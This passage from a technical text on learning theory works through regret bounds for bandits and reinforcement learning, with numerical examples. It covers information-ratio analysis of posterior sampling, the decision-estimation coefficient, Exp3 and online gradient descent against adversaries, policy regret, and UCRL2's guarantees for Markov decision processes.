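The analysis of UCB1 counted pulls. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, count information instead. Let A* be the best arm, which is random from the agent's point of view, and let p(a) be the probability that it is arm a. The entropy H(A*) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) measures the agent's uncertainty about it. The entropy is ln K if all K arms are equally likely to be best, and zero if the agent is certain. The information gain I in a round is the amount by which the agent expects the entropy to fall when it sees the result. The information ratio is

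Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / I,

with both quantities computed from the posterior at the start of the round. If Γ is small, the agent risks large regret only in rounds from which it expects to learn a lot about which arm is best.

In the first round with two uniform priors, the better lever pays with probability 2/3 on average and a randomly chosen one with probability 1/2, so the expected regret is 1/6. Whether or not the chosen lever pays, one lever then has a 2/3 probability of being the better one, up from 1/2. The entropy of the better lever's identity therefore falls by 0.0566, from 0.693 to 0.637, and the information ratio is (1/6)²/0.0566 = 0.49.

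Now suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. The expected regret in round t is then at most √(Γ × I_t), where I_t is that round's information gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √I_t over T rounds is at most √(T × ΣI_t). By the chain rule for information, the expected gains from successive rounds add up to the information that the whole history provides about A*, and this can't exceed the initial entropy. Therefore

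Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ × H(A*) × T).

Nothing in this derivation depends on how the agent chooses its arms. Posterior sampling comes in only when we bound Γ.

### Why the ratio is at most K/2

Under posterior sampling, p(a) is also the probability that the agent pulls arm a. Let m(a) be that arm's expected reward, and let m(a | b) be its expected reward on the assumption that arm b is best. The best arm earns Σ p(a) m(a | a) on average and the agent earns Σ p(a) m(a), so

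expected regret = Σ p(a) (m(a | a) − m(a)).

1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of this sum is at most K Σ p(a)² (m(a | a) − m(a))².
2. That expression covers only the cases where the pulled arm is the best arm. Adding the other pairs can only increase it, which gives K Σ p(a) p(b) (m(a | b) − m(a))², summed over all a and b.
3. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds each squared difference by half the KL divergence between arm a's reward distribution given that b is best and its ordinary predicted distribution.
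4. The average of these divergences, with weights p(a)p(b), is exactly the information gain.

The squared regret is therefore at most (K/2) × I. For two levers the limit is 1, about twice the actual 0.49. Nearly all of the difference comes from the pairs added in step 2.

With K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, Γ is at most 5 and H(A*) is at most ln 10 = 2.30, so Bayesian regret is at most √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or about 339. The gap-free bound for UCB1 in the same setting is about 5,450, but it holds for every machine, while the 339 bounds only the average regret over the prior.

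The bound improves if the agent starts with useful knowledge. If the prior gives one arm a 91% chance of being best and each of the others 1%, the entropy is 0.50 and the bound falls to 158. Russo and Van Roy report that Bubeck and Liu proved a bound of 14√(KT), which has no ln K factor. Because of its large constant, it is smaller than √(½KT ln K) only when ln K exceeds 392. For some priors, no policy can have regret below √(KT)/20, which is about 16 in this example.

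Structure also lowers the ratio. In a linear bandit with d dimensions, Γ is at most d/2 regardless of the number of arms. With 1,000 arms, ten dimensions and 10,000 rounds, this reduces the regret bound from about 5,880 to 588. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) applies the same ratio to another structured family.

### Information-directed sampling

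Posterior sampling pulls only arms that might be best, so it never pulls an arm that is certainly not best, even if that arm is very informative. Russo and Van Roy (2014) give an extreme example in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. One of K arms gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the others give 0. An additional arm gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the best arm, so a single pull of it identifies the best arm.

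The additional arm's reward is never more than 1/2, so posterior sampling never pulls it. With K = 1,000 equally likely winners, the agent tries the ordinary arms one at a time and loses about 500 in reward on average before finding the right one. Pulling the additional arm first would keep the loss below 1.

In every round, information-directed sampling chooses the distribution over arms that minimises the information ratio. In the example, an ordinary arm has a ratio of about 126 in the first round, because a failure rules out only one candidate. The revealing arm has a ratio of 0.14, so the agent pulls it. Since the minimum ratio can't exceed that of posterior sampling, any bound on Γ for posterior sampling also gives a regret bound for information-directed sampling.

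A rule that depends only on the agent's current beliefs sometimes needs to randomize. Suppose a safe lever pays with a known probability of 1/2, and a risky one pays with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. Consider a deterministic rule that depends only on the current probability that the risky lever is good. If the rule chooses the safe lever at some value of this probability, the pull leaves the value unchanged, so the agent pulls the safe lever forever. If the rule chooses the risky lever at every value, the agent keeps pulling it even when it is bad. Either way, regret grows linearly for some prior. When the probability that the risky lever is good is 0.1, posterior sampling pulls it 10% of the time and information-directed sampling 12.5%.

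The denominator measures only information about which arm is best, because other knowledge of the environment may have no bearing on the choice. If an agent already knows that showing a customer every product is optimal, it has no reason to find out how the customer ranks them. In simulations of ordinary and linear bandits, Russo and Van Roy found that their method outperformed both UCB algorithms and posterior sampling. However, the information gain can be hard to compute, whereas posterior sampling only needs to draw an environment from the posterior and find the best action for it.

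### The worst case and the wrong prior

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, stress that the proof of the Bayesian bound needs the agent's prior to be the true one. Otherwise step 4 fails, because the information the agent expects to gain need not match what it learns.

For simple bandits, other proofs give worst-case guarantees. Agrawal and Goyal showed that posterior sampling with independent uniform priors and rewards of 0 or 1 has worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T). The uniform prior is part of the algorithm, and the bound doesn't assume that the arms' mean rewards were drawn from it. For linear bandits with a normal prior, the worst-case bound that Russo and Van Roy quote grows like d², whereas their Bayesian bound grows like d. Foster and Rakhlin report that the Bayesian analysis extends to much richer problems, while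 the worst-case analysis is limited to simple bandit variants.

A slightly wrong prior does limited harm. If no environment is more than C times as likely in reality as under the agent's prior, the true average regret is at most C times the average under the prior, because regret is non-negative. With C = 2, the bound rises from 339 to 679. If instead the prior and the true distribution differ by at most 0.01 in the probability of any event, the average regret over 10,000 rounds rises by at most 100, because regret lies between 0 and 10,000.

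Posterior sampling can perform very badly with a wrong prior, even one that rules nothing out. In the example with the safe and risky levers, suppose the risky one is good but the agent initially gives this a probability of one in a million. Posterior sampling then pulls it with probability one in a million per round until the first pull. Over 100,000 rounds there is a 90% chance that the agent never tries it, so its expected regret is at least 22,600 coins out of a possible 25,000. UCB1's expected regret would be at most about 370 coins.

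The information-theoretic theorem still holds in this example. The entropy of the agent's prior is about 0.000015, so the theorem bounds Bayesian regret at 1.2 coins. The machine with the good risky lever has so little prior weight that its large regret adds less than 0.03 coins to this average. Dividing 1.2 by that weight gives a useless bound of 1.2 million coins on the regret for this machine.

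### A coefficient that needs no prior

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) expresses a similar trade-off between regret and information without a prior. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced it for a class of models, each of which assigns a distribution of outcomes to every action. The definition uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions,

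D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over outcomes x.

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 if P and Q are equal and 2 if they share no outcomes. Some authors halve it. For levers that pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.0101, about half their KL divergence. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and never infinite. It is 0.59 between a lever that pays half the time and one that always pays.

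The DEC is the value of a one-round game. The learner has a reference model M̄, its current estimate of the environment, and chooses a distribution p over actions. An opponent then picks the true model M from the class. In the offset form, the opponent receives the learner's regret minus a charge for being detectable:

dec(λ, M̄) = min over p of max over M of E[regret of a under M − λ D²(M(a), M̄(a))],

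where the action a is drawn from p. The number λ sets the price of information. (The papers call it γ, which has nothing to do with discounting.) If the value is small, then whatever the true model is, the learner either has little regret or sees results that differ noticeably from its estimate's predictions. The coefficient of the class is the largest value over all reference models, including mixtures of models in the class, because many estimators output mixtures.

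The constrained form replaces the penalty with a limit. The opponent may choose only models for which the expected value of D²(M(a), M̄(a)) is at most ε², and the coefficient is the regret it can then force. It directly measures how much regret the learner must accept while its observations can't yet distinguish the true model from the estimate.

The offset form bounds the constrained one. When the constraint holds, the penalty is at most λε², so the regret is at most the offset value plus λε², for any λ. (If the offset value is negative, we replace it with zero.) Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, show that the converse does not hold in general, so the two forms are not equivalent.

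### Estimation-to-Decisions

The game leads directly to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round:

1. an estimator produces a model M̂ from the data so far;
2. the learner solves the game with M̂ as the reference model;
3. the learner draws an action from the resulting distribution p and passes the outcome to the estimator.

The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. In each round, add and subtract λ times the expected squared distance between M̂ and the truth. The true model is one of the opponent's options, so the regret minus this charge is at most the DEC. Summing over rounds gives

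regret ≤ T × dec(λ) + λ × Est,

where Est is the estimator's total squared error. Realizability enters when we treat the true model as one of the opponent's options. If the truth lies outside the class, the value of the game says nothing about regret on it.

For a class of N models, good estimators keep Est to order ln N. The learner's own choices determine which actions test the estimate, so a model that fits past data well may still be wrong about the next action. Foster, Han and colleagues point out in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* that applying least squares directly gives no useful guarantee in this setting, although a method that keeps a weight for every model does. They prove that any estimator that fits past data can be converted into a suitable one, but in general not efficiently.

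### The coefficient of a finite bandit

Consider two levers with equal estimated means. By symmetry, the learner pulls each with probability 1/2. To simplify the calculation, replace the squared Hellinger distance with the squared difference in means. Suppose the opponent raises one lever's mean by u and lowers the other's by u. The regret is then u and the penalty is λu². Their difference, u − λu², is largest at u = 1/(2λ), where it equals 1/(4λ).

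Foster and Rakhlin show that for K arms with unrestricted means, this version of the coefficient is exactly (K − 1)/(4λ). The optimal strategy is inverse gap weighting, which pulls each arm with probability 1/(c + 4λ × gap), where the gap is the highest estimated mean minus the arm's own, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are two arms and their estimated means differ by 0.2, the learner pulls the worse-looking one 11% of the time at λ = 10 and 1.2% of the time at λ = 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, the squared difference in means is at most the squared Hellinger distance, so (K − 1)/(4λ) is also an upper bound on the original coefficient.

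Posterior sampling leads to almost the same number. By the minimax theorem, the game has the same value if the opponent first announces a prior over models and the learner then responds. If the learner matches probabilities, the first two steps of the K/2 proof show that its expected regret is at most √(KV), where V is the expected squared difference from the reference model. Since √(KV) − λV is at most K/(4λ), the coefficient is too. This Bayesian argument works for every prior, so the resulting guarantee doesn't require one.

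The DEC also takes into account information that posterior sampling does not. Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code" example has about a million ordinary arms and 20 code arms. Each code arm's mean reward is 0 or −1, depending on one binary digit of the best arm's number. Posterior sampling and UCB never pull a code arm.

To bound the DEC, let the learner pull the arm that its estimate rates best with probability 1 − η, and otherwise pull a random code arm. If the estimate has the right best arm, the only regret comes from exploring and is at most 2η. If it has the wrong one, at least one digit differs, so the charge is at least λη/20, while regret is at most 2. Setting η = 40/λ makes the value at most 80/λ in both cases. For a million unrelated arms it would be about 262,000/λ. (This argument covers reference models in the class, and a slightly different distribution handles mixtures.)

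### How closely the bounds match

For any class of N models, Foster and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret with the same form, up to logarithmic factors:

- every algorithm has regret of at least T times the constrained DEC at ε ≈ 1/√T;
- a refined version of E2D has regret of at most T times the constrained DEC at ε ≈ √(ln N/T).

The 2021 lower bound covered only part of the class and did not allow mixtures as reference models. The 2023 version removes both restrictions, so the only remaining gap is between the two values of ε, which comes from having to estimate the model.

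For K unrelated arms, adding λε² to the offset value and minimizing over λ shows that the constrained DEC is at most ε√(K − 1). At ε = 1/√T, multiplying by T gives √((K − 1)T), which matches the rate of the earlier lower bound. The upper bound on regret is larger by a factor of √(ln N). If each of ten arms can have 100 possible means, N is 100¹⁰ and this factor is about 6.8. UCB1's guarantee shows that the factor is unnecessary here, up to a logarithmic factor in T.

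In linear bandits, the upper bound is the accurate one. The DEC gives a lower bound of order √(dT), but the optimal rate is d√T, which is ten times as large when d = 100. The estimation term supplies the missing factor of √d, because the logarithm of the number of models grows roughly in proportion to d. Deleting that term from the upper bound would therefore make the theorem false, and Foster and colleagues leave open what role it should play.

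*Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Glasgow and Rakhlin, 2023) removes the logarithmic factor from the lower bound for bandits with normally distributed noise. The simplest version of the bound has an explicit constant of 1/36, but it requires the coefficient to be at least 216ε. An unstructured bandit with K arms has a coefficient of at most ε√(K − 1), so this version applies only to unstructured bandits with more than 46,000 arms.

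## Adversarial bandits and online convex optimization

The bandit bounds so far relied on each arm having something fixed about it, such as a mean reward or a guaranteed minimum. An adversarial bandit has no such regularity. Each of K arms has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and an adversary who knows the agent's algorithm, but not the outcomes of its random choices, fills in the whole table of losses before the game. Hindsight regret compares the agent with the best single arm for that table:

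E[agent's total loss] − min over arms i of (total loss of arm i).

The best arm *in each round* is too strict a benchmark. If one arm, drawn at random each round, has loss 0 and the rest have loss 1, every agent loses 1 − 1/K per round on average, while the benchmark's loss is 0. The best single arm can be a weak benchmark, though. If one of two arms is perfect for the first half of the game and useless for the second, and the other is the reverse, an agent that picks at random throughout has zero regret. For this reason, Lattimore and Szepesvári warn against assuming that adversarial algorithms suit changing environments.

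### Why the agent has to randomise

An adversary can predict a deterministic agent's choices, so in each round it can assign loss 1 to the arm the agent will pull and 0 to the others. After T rounds, the agent's total loss is T. The total losses of the K arms also sum to T, so at least one arm has total loss at most T/K, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K). UCB1 is deterministic, so it has linear regret on some loss table.

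An agent can still do badly when it sees every arm's loss after each round ("full feedback"). For example, the rule "follow the leader" picks the arm with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose there are two arms, and in round 1 the left arm loses 0.5 and the right arm loses 0. From then on, exactly one arm loses 1 each round, starting with the right and alternating. The leader is always the arm that is about to lose, so the agent loses 1 in every round from the second on, while each arm loses only about half as much in total. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an equivalent example and attributes the failure to the rule's instability.

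### Exponential weights

A more stable rule, the exponential weights algorithm (also known as Hedge), gives arm i the weight exp(−η × its total loss so far), where η > 0 is the learning rate. It then picks each arm with probability proportional to its weight. With two arms and η = 0.0235, an arm that has lost 50 more than the other still has a 24% chance of being picked.

The regret proof tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at K. Let M be the agent's expected total loss and L* the best arm's total loss.

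At the end of the game, W is at least the best arm's own weight, exp(−ηL*). In each round, W gets multiplied by the average of exp(−η × loss) under the agent's own probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the agent's expected loss in that round. Multiplying over all rounds gives

exp(−ηL*) ≤ final W ≤ K exp(−ηM + η²T/8).

So if the agent loses a lot, the total weight must shrink a lot, which can happen only if even the best arm has done badly. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

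M − L* ≤ ln(K)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln(K)/T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most √(½T ln K). Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 59 for two arms and 186 for a thousand. On the alternating table, the agent picks each arm with probability very close to one half, and its regret is about 30.

### Exp3

A bandit agent sees only the loss of the arm it pulled, so Exp3 runs exponential weights on estimated losses. If the agent had probability p of pulling the arm it chose, it estimates that arm's loss as the observed loss divided by p, and every other arm's loss as 0. An arm with loss 0.6 and probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 6 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but its variance is large when p is small.

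Large estimates break the step that used Hoeffding's lemma. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, valid for x ≥ 0, replaces it, and the term η²/8 becomes η²/2 times the sum over arms of p × (estimate)². An arm with loss ℓ contributes, on average,

p × p × (ℓ/p)² = ℓ² ≤ 1.

The small probabilities cancel, because the agent rarely pulls the arms with the noisiest estimates. The sum is at most K on average, so the regret is at most ln(K)/η + ηTK/2. With the best η this is

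√(2TK ln K).

For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 679, compared with 107 under full feedback. No algorithm can do much better, because a stochastic bandit is an adversarial bandit with a randomly drawn table, so the earlier lower bound of order √(KT) still applies.

Exp3's regret can be far larger in individual runs than in expectation. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe, for every sufficiently large T, a table on which the realised regret is at least T/4 with probability above 1/131. This is consistent with the √T bound on expected regret because hindsight regret can be negative. An agent that switches arms at a good moment can do better than any fixed arm, and such lucky runs offset the terrible ones. If regret were never negative, Markov's inequality would make the terrible runs ever rarer as T grows. A variant called Exp3-IX divides by p plus a small constant, which biases the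 estimates slightly but keeps regret to order √(TK ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Online gradient descent

In online convex optimization, the agent picks a point x from a convex set in each round, then sees a convex loss function f and loses f(x). The benchmark is the best fixed point in hindsight. For example, a traffic-light controller might choose what share x of each minute's green time to give one road, with x between 0 and 1. It would then lose (x − d)², where d is the share that would have suited that minute's traffic.

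Online gradient descent moves from x to x − ηg, where g is the gradient of the latest loss at x. If that leaves the set, the agent moves to the nearest point inside it. Let D be the largest distance between two points of the set, G the largest length of a gradient, and x* the best fixed point. The proof tracks the squared distance to x*. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside, so

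|new x − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − 2η g·(x − x*) + η²G².

By convexity, the regret in this round, f(x) − f(x*), is at most g·(x − x*). A round with high regret therefore brings the agent closer to x*, apart from the small last term. The squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero, so summing over rounds gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 = GD√T, with η = D/(G√T).

For the traffic light, D = 1 and G = 2, so the regret over 10,000 minutes is at most 200. The textbook's version shrinks the step size in proportion to 1/√t, so it doesn't need to know T, but the constant in the bound rises from 1 to 3/2. The √T rate is the best possible for general convex losses, though strongly curved losses like the traffic light's allow regret of order ln T.

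### Exponential weights as mirror descent

The probabilities of playing each of K arms form a point p in the simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1. The expected loss is linear in p, so online gradient descent applies. The simplex has diameter D = √2 and the gradients have norm at most G = √K, so the regret is at most √(2KT). With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 4,472, far above the bound of 186 for exponential weights.

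The difference comes from how the two algorithms measure distance. The gradient step is the point that minimises

η g·x + ½|x − current x|².

Mirror descent puts another measure of distance in place of the second term. On the simplex, take the KL divergence D(p, q), where q is the current point. Write ℓᵢ for the loss of arm i. Setting the derivative for each arm to zero, with a constant c to keep the sum at 1, gives

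ηℓᵢ + ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 + c = 0, so pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ).

This is the exponential weights update. The starting distance also explains the better bound. The KL divergence from any point of the simplex to the uniform distribution is at most ln K, which replaces D²/2 in the gradient proof. The size of a loss vector is now measured by its largest entry, which is at most 1 for any number of arms.

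### The adversary as a prior

The minimax equality from the discussion of Bayesian regret applies here with loss tables as the environments. If losses are 0 or 1, there are finitely many tables and deterministic policies, so the lowest worst-case hindsight regret equals the lowest Bayesian regret under the hardest prior over tables. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (2009) develops this view of regret.

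Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two levers loses 1. Every policy then loses T/2 on average over T rounds, even if the agent knows how the losses are generated. The lever with the smaller total loss at the end loses about 0.4√T less than that on average. With full feedback over 10,000 rounds, no policy can therefore guarantee regret below about 40, and exponential weights guarantees at most 59. The regret in this example arises only because the benchmark lever is chosen in hindsight. Both levers have the same expected loss, so every agent has zero expected regret against a lever fixed in advance.

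The equality can also prove upper bounds. The information-ratio argument for posterior sampling never uses independence between rounds, so it works for any prior over tables if A* is the best arm in hindsight. The same bound of √(½KT ln K) therefore holds under every prior, and by the equality some policy has worst-case regret within this bound. The bound is half of Exp3's, but the argument doesn't show which policy achieves it.

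### An adversary that reacts

If the adversary can choose each round's losses after seeing the agent's earlier moves, the proof for Exp3 still holds, but the regret it bounds can stop being meaningful.

Suppose an adversary assigns no loss in the first round. Every later pull of either lever has a loss of 1 if the agent's first pull was left, and 0 if it was right. An agent that starts with left loses 9,999 over 10,000 rounds, but its hindsight regret is zero because the other lever would have had the same loss in every round. The benchmark changes the agent's pulls but keeps the adversary's reactions to the original ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm could achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into assigning high losses to every alternative.

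They propose policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost if it had played one arm from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. In the example, the agent that starts with left has a policy regret of 9,999.

Policy regret is a more meaningful measure, but no algorithm can keep it sublinear against every reacting adversary. For any algorithm, let y be its most likely first move, with probability p ≥ 1/K. The adversary assigns zero loss in the first round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first move was y and 0 otherwise. As in the problem of Heaven and Hell, the first move determines all later losses. The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing any move other than y gives zero loss, so policy regret is linear in T. (Arora and colleagues write pT, overlooking the zero loss in the first round.)

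Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary remembers only the agent's last m moves. Arora and colleagues have the agent repeat each chosen arm for a batch of τ rounds and pass only the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary has forgotten everything before it, so the losses are those the agent would have had by always playing that arm. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

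τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For Exp3 with two arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, the best batch length is about 113, which gives a bound of about 26,700. Exp3's hindsight regret over the same number of rounds would be at most 1,665.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret ensures low hindsight regret. A prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move suggests why it doesn't. In this example, the agent loses 0.3 per round under mutual cooperation, 0.7 under mutual defection, 0 when it defects against a cooperator, and 1 when it cooperates with a defector. An agent that always cooperates has zero policy regret, since constant defection would more than double its loss in a long game. But its hindsight regret is 0.3 per round, because the hindsight benchmark defects against an opponent that keeps cooperating.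 Constant defection has zero hindsight regret but a policy regret of about 0.4 per round.

### Agnostic guarantees

Agnostic guarantees extend hindsight regret from arms to policies by comparing the agent with the best policy in a class. Given N policies that each recommend an arm in every round, Exp4 runs exponential weights over the policies, using estimated losses. Slivkins bounds its regret against the best policy by 2√3 × √(TK ln N) + 1 when the adversary fixes the losses and recommendations in advance. With K = 10 arms, N = 1,000,000 policies and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the bound is about 40,700, or 4% of the largest possible loss.

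The logarithmic dependence on N requires few arms, so that one pull tests every policy that recommended that arm, about a tenth of them on average. If the environment has states, a policy's value depends on a whole sequence of actions, and treating each policy as its own arm makes K equal to N. For a million policies and a million rounds, Exp3's regret bound is then above five million, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds. This explains why Kosoy and Pathak describe agnostic bandit regret as growing like the square root of the number of policies and call large classes hopeless.

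A cleverer algorithm can't remove the difficulty in general. Consider episodes of 50 binary choices in which the state is the record of choices so far and only one complete sequence pays. If the class contains a policy for each sequence, an episode tests just one of about 10¹⁵ candidates. A labelled example in classification, by contrast, tests every classifier at once. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, quote the general result. For some policy classes, getting within ε of the best policy takes a number of samples of order

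min(A^H, N, SA)/ε²,

where A is the number of actions, H the length of an episode and S the number of states. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state.

This bound does not apply to some large classes. If each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else, order H³/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. Every episode under such a policy contains at most one action 1, so a few exploratory policies cover all the possible episodes. Jia and colleagues generalise this with the "spanning capacity", the largest number of state-action pairs that the class can reach at any one step of a deterministic MDP. A small capacity is essentially necessary and sufficient for learning with a simulator. They show that it is not sufficient without one by constructing a class of small capacity that takes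 more than polynomially many episodes to learn.

Another approach is to restrict the adversary. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies classification where the adversary must draw each input from a distribution in a given class. Threshold classifiers are unlearnable against an unrestricted adversary but become learnable if no distribution in the class concentrates too heavily on a small region.

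Robust bandits also restrict the adversary, but the agent has to learn the restriction. The benchmark is the maximin value of the true law instead of the best policy in hindsight. Kosoy and Pathak present this approach as an alternative to agnostic learning. The maximin benchmark is easier to meet, because the best arm in hindsight does at least as well on average as an arm with a guaranteed reward. Exp3 is therefore enough when there are few arms, and robust bandits are meant for problems with too many arms or policies for Exp3.

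Infra-regret bounds offer no protection against an adversary that sets every arm's reward to zero after a wrong first move. Any law that this adversary obeys must allow zero reward on every arm, so the law's maximin value is zero, and an agent that receives no reward has no infra-regret.

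## Regret, mixing times and PAC guarantees in Markov decision processes

A bad pull in a bandit reduces reward only in that round. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action also affects which choices the agent has later, so one mistake can reduce reward for many steps. A regret bound for MDPs therefore depends on how long the agent takes to recover from exploration.

An agent in a corridor with eleven positions moves one position left or right per step. It earns 1 for each step it spends at the right end and nothing anywhere else. Moving right at the right end keeps it in place. If it leaves to check whether the left end has something better, it goes 19 steps without reward before it gets back.

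Regret over T steps is usually defined here as Tρ* minus the reward the agent collects, where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve. In the corridor, ρ* is 1, so an agent that starts at the left end has a regret of 10 even if it knows the layout.

### Diameter, mixing times and bias span

The diameter D of an MDP is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that pair. It depends on the transitions but not on the rewards. The corridor has a diameter of 10. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced this measure in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*.

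Fixing the policy in an MDP gives a Markov chain. The chain's mixing time is the number of steps until the distribution of the state is close to its long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. Some chains never mix. Suppose an MDP has two states, A and B, and every action moves the agent to the other state. An agent that starts in A is in A after an even number of steps and in B after an odd number, so the distribution never settles. The mixing time is therefore infinite, even though the MDP's diameter is 1.

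*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) defines the return-mixing time as the number of steps after which a policy's expected average reward stays within ε of its long-run value. Only the average reward has to settle. If a policy alternates between A, with reward 1, and B, with reward 0, the average over n steps is exactly 1/2 when n is even and off by 1/(2n) when n is odd, so the return-mixing time for ε = 0.01 is 50.

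The bias span H is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under an optimal policy. Starting at the right end of the corridor instead of the left adds 10 to the total reward. In the cycle, starting in A instead of B puts the agent 1 ahead after an odd number of steps and level after an even number, so the span is the average lead, 1/2.

| Measure | Depends on | Two-state cycle | Corridor |
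|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | transitions | 1 | 10 |
| Mixing time | transitions, policy | infinite | 10 |
| Return-mixing time, ε = 0.01 | transitions, policy, rewards | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bias span | transitions, rewards | 0.5 | 10 |

The corridor's return-mixing time is 1,000 because the average reward from the left end is 1 − 10/n after n steps. Jaksch and colleagues point out that this time can be about D/ε in general, so a bound stated in terms of it has an extra dependence on ε that is easy to miss.

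With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never more than the diameter D, because an agent in a bad state can reach a good one in at most D steps on average, missing at most D in reward. The span can be much smaller than D, and would be zero if every position in the corridor gave the same reward.

Diameter and mixing time have no such relation. If each action in the two-state cycle moves the agent only half the time, the chain mixes in one step and the diameter rises to 2. If every action instead leads to A with probability 0.999 and to B with probability 0.001, the chain again mixes in one step, but the diameter is 1,000.

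### Communicating MDPs

An MDP is communicating if its diameter is finite. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to requiring that, for any two states, some policy has a positive probability of eventually getting from the first to the second.

The assumption of a finite diameter D excludes traps because the agent can return from any state it reaches while exploring in at most D steps on average. The resulting normalised discounted loss is at most (1 − γ)D, which tends to zero as γ tends to 1. HeavenHell has an infinite diameter because no policy leads out of hell.

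Having no traps is a weaker condition on a class than being communicating. For example, the safe with the unknown code never closes once it has been opened, so its diameter is infinite, but an agent can still learn to open it. Some theorems cover weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. These MDPs have a finite span even when their diameter is infinite.

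### How UCRL2 works

Jaksch and colleagues' UCRL2 algorithm extends UCB's optimism from single arms to whole MDPs. Its only inputs are the states, the actions and the allowed failure probability δ. It repeats three steps.

1. **Build the confidence set.** For each state-action pair with N visits so far, it records the average reward and the frequency of each next state. At time t, it keeps every MDP whose mean rewards are within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2N)) of those averages, and whose transition probabilities differ from the frequencies by at most √(14S ln(2At/δ)/N), adding up the absolute differences. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
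2. **Plan optimistically.** Among all these MDPs and all policies, it looks for the combination with the highest average reward, to within 1/√t. For each action, the planner shifts as much probability as the set allows from the worst next states to the best one.
3. **Follow the plan for an episode.** The agent keeps the policy until some state-action pair has had as many visits during the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

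These episodes don't reset the environment. They give the agent time to carry out plans that need many steps, whereas an agent that replanned constantly might keep turning back. There are also few of them. With five states and two actions, UCRL2 computes at most about 266 policies in 125 million steps.

The confidence sets are wide enough that, in an MDP of this size with δ = 0.05, the planner can still move 49 percentage points of probability to the best next state after 10,000 steps spread evenly, or 1,000 visits to each state-action pair.

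The regret proof follows the same pattern as UCB1's. On the good event that the true MDP is in the confidence set, the optimistic average reward is at least ρ*, apart from the small planning error. The regret then comes mainly from the difference between the planner's transition probabilities and the true ones. Misplaced probability costs at most the difference in value between states, and the walking argument limits that difference to D. An error of order √(S/N) in the probabilities therefore costs at most order D√(S/N). Adding up 1/√N over all visits gives order √(SAT), so the total is of order

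D√S × √(SAT) = DS√(AT), up to logarithms.

Random luck in the transitions adds a martingale, which the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality keeps to order D√T. Each change of policy adds at most D.

### The bound in numbers

With its constants, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T > 1,

regret ≤ 34DS√(AT ln(T/δ)).

Take D = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and δ = 0.05. The bound becomes 1,700√(2T ln(20T)), which is about 9.9 million after a million steps. But regret can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless at that point. It falls below T only when

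T > 5,780,000 × ln(20T),

which happens at about 125 million steps. At one decision per second, that takes four years. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 per step takes about 15 billion steps. The algorithm may do well much earlier, but this theorem doesn't show it.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some MDP whenever S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S and T is at least DSA.

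The construction starts with two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Every action switches states with the same small probability, except for one action in the zero-reward state that switches slightly more often. When many copies are joined and only one has this better action, the learner must search for it among many state-action pairs, as in a bandit problem.

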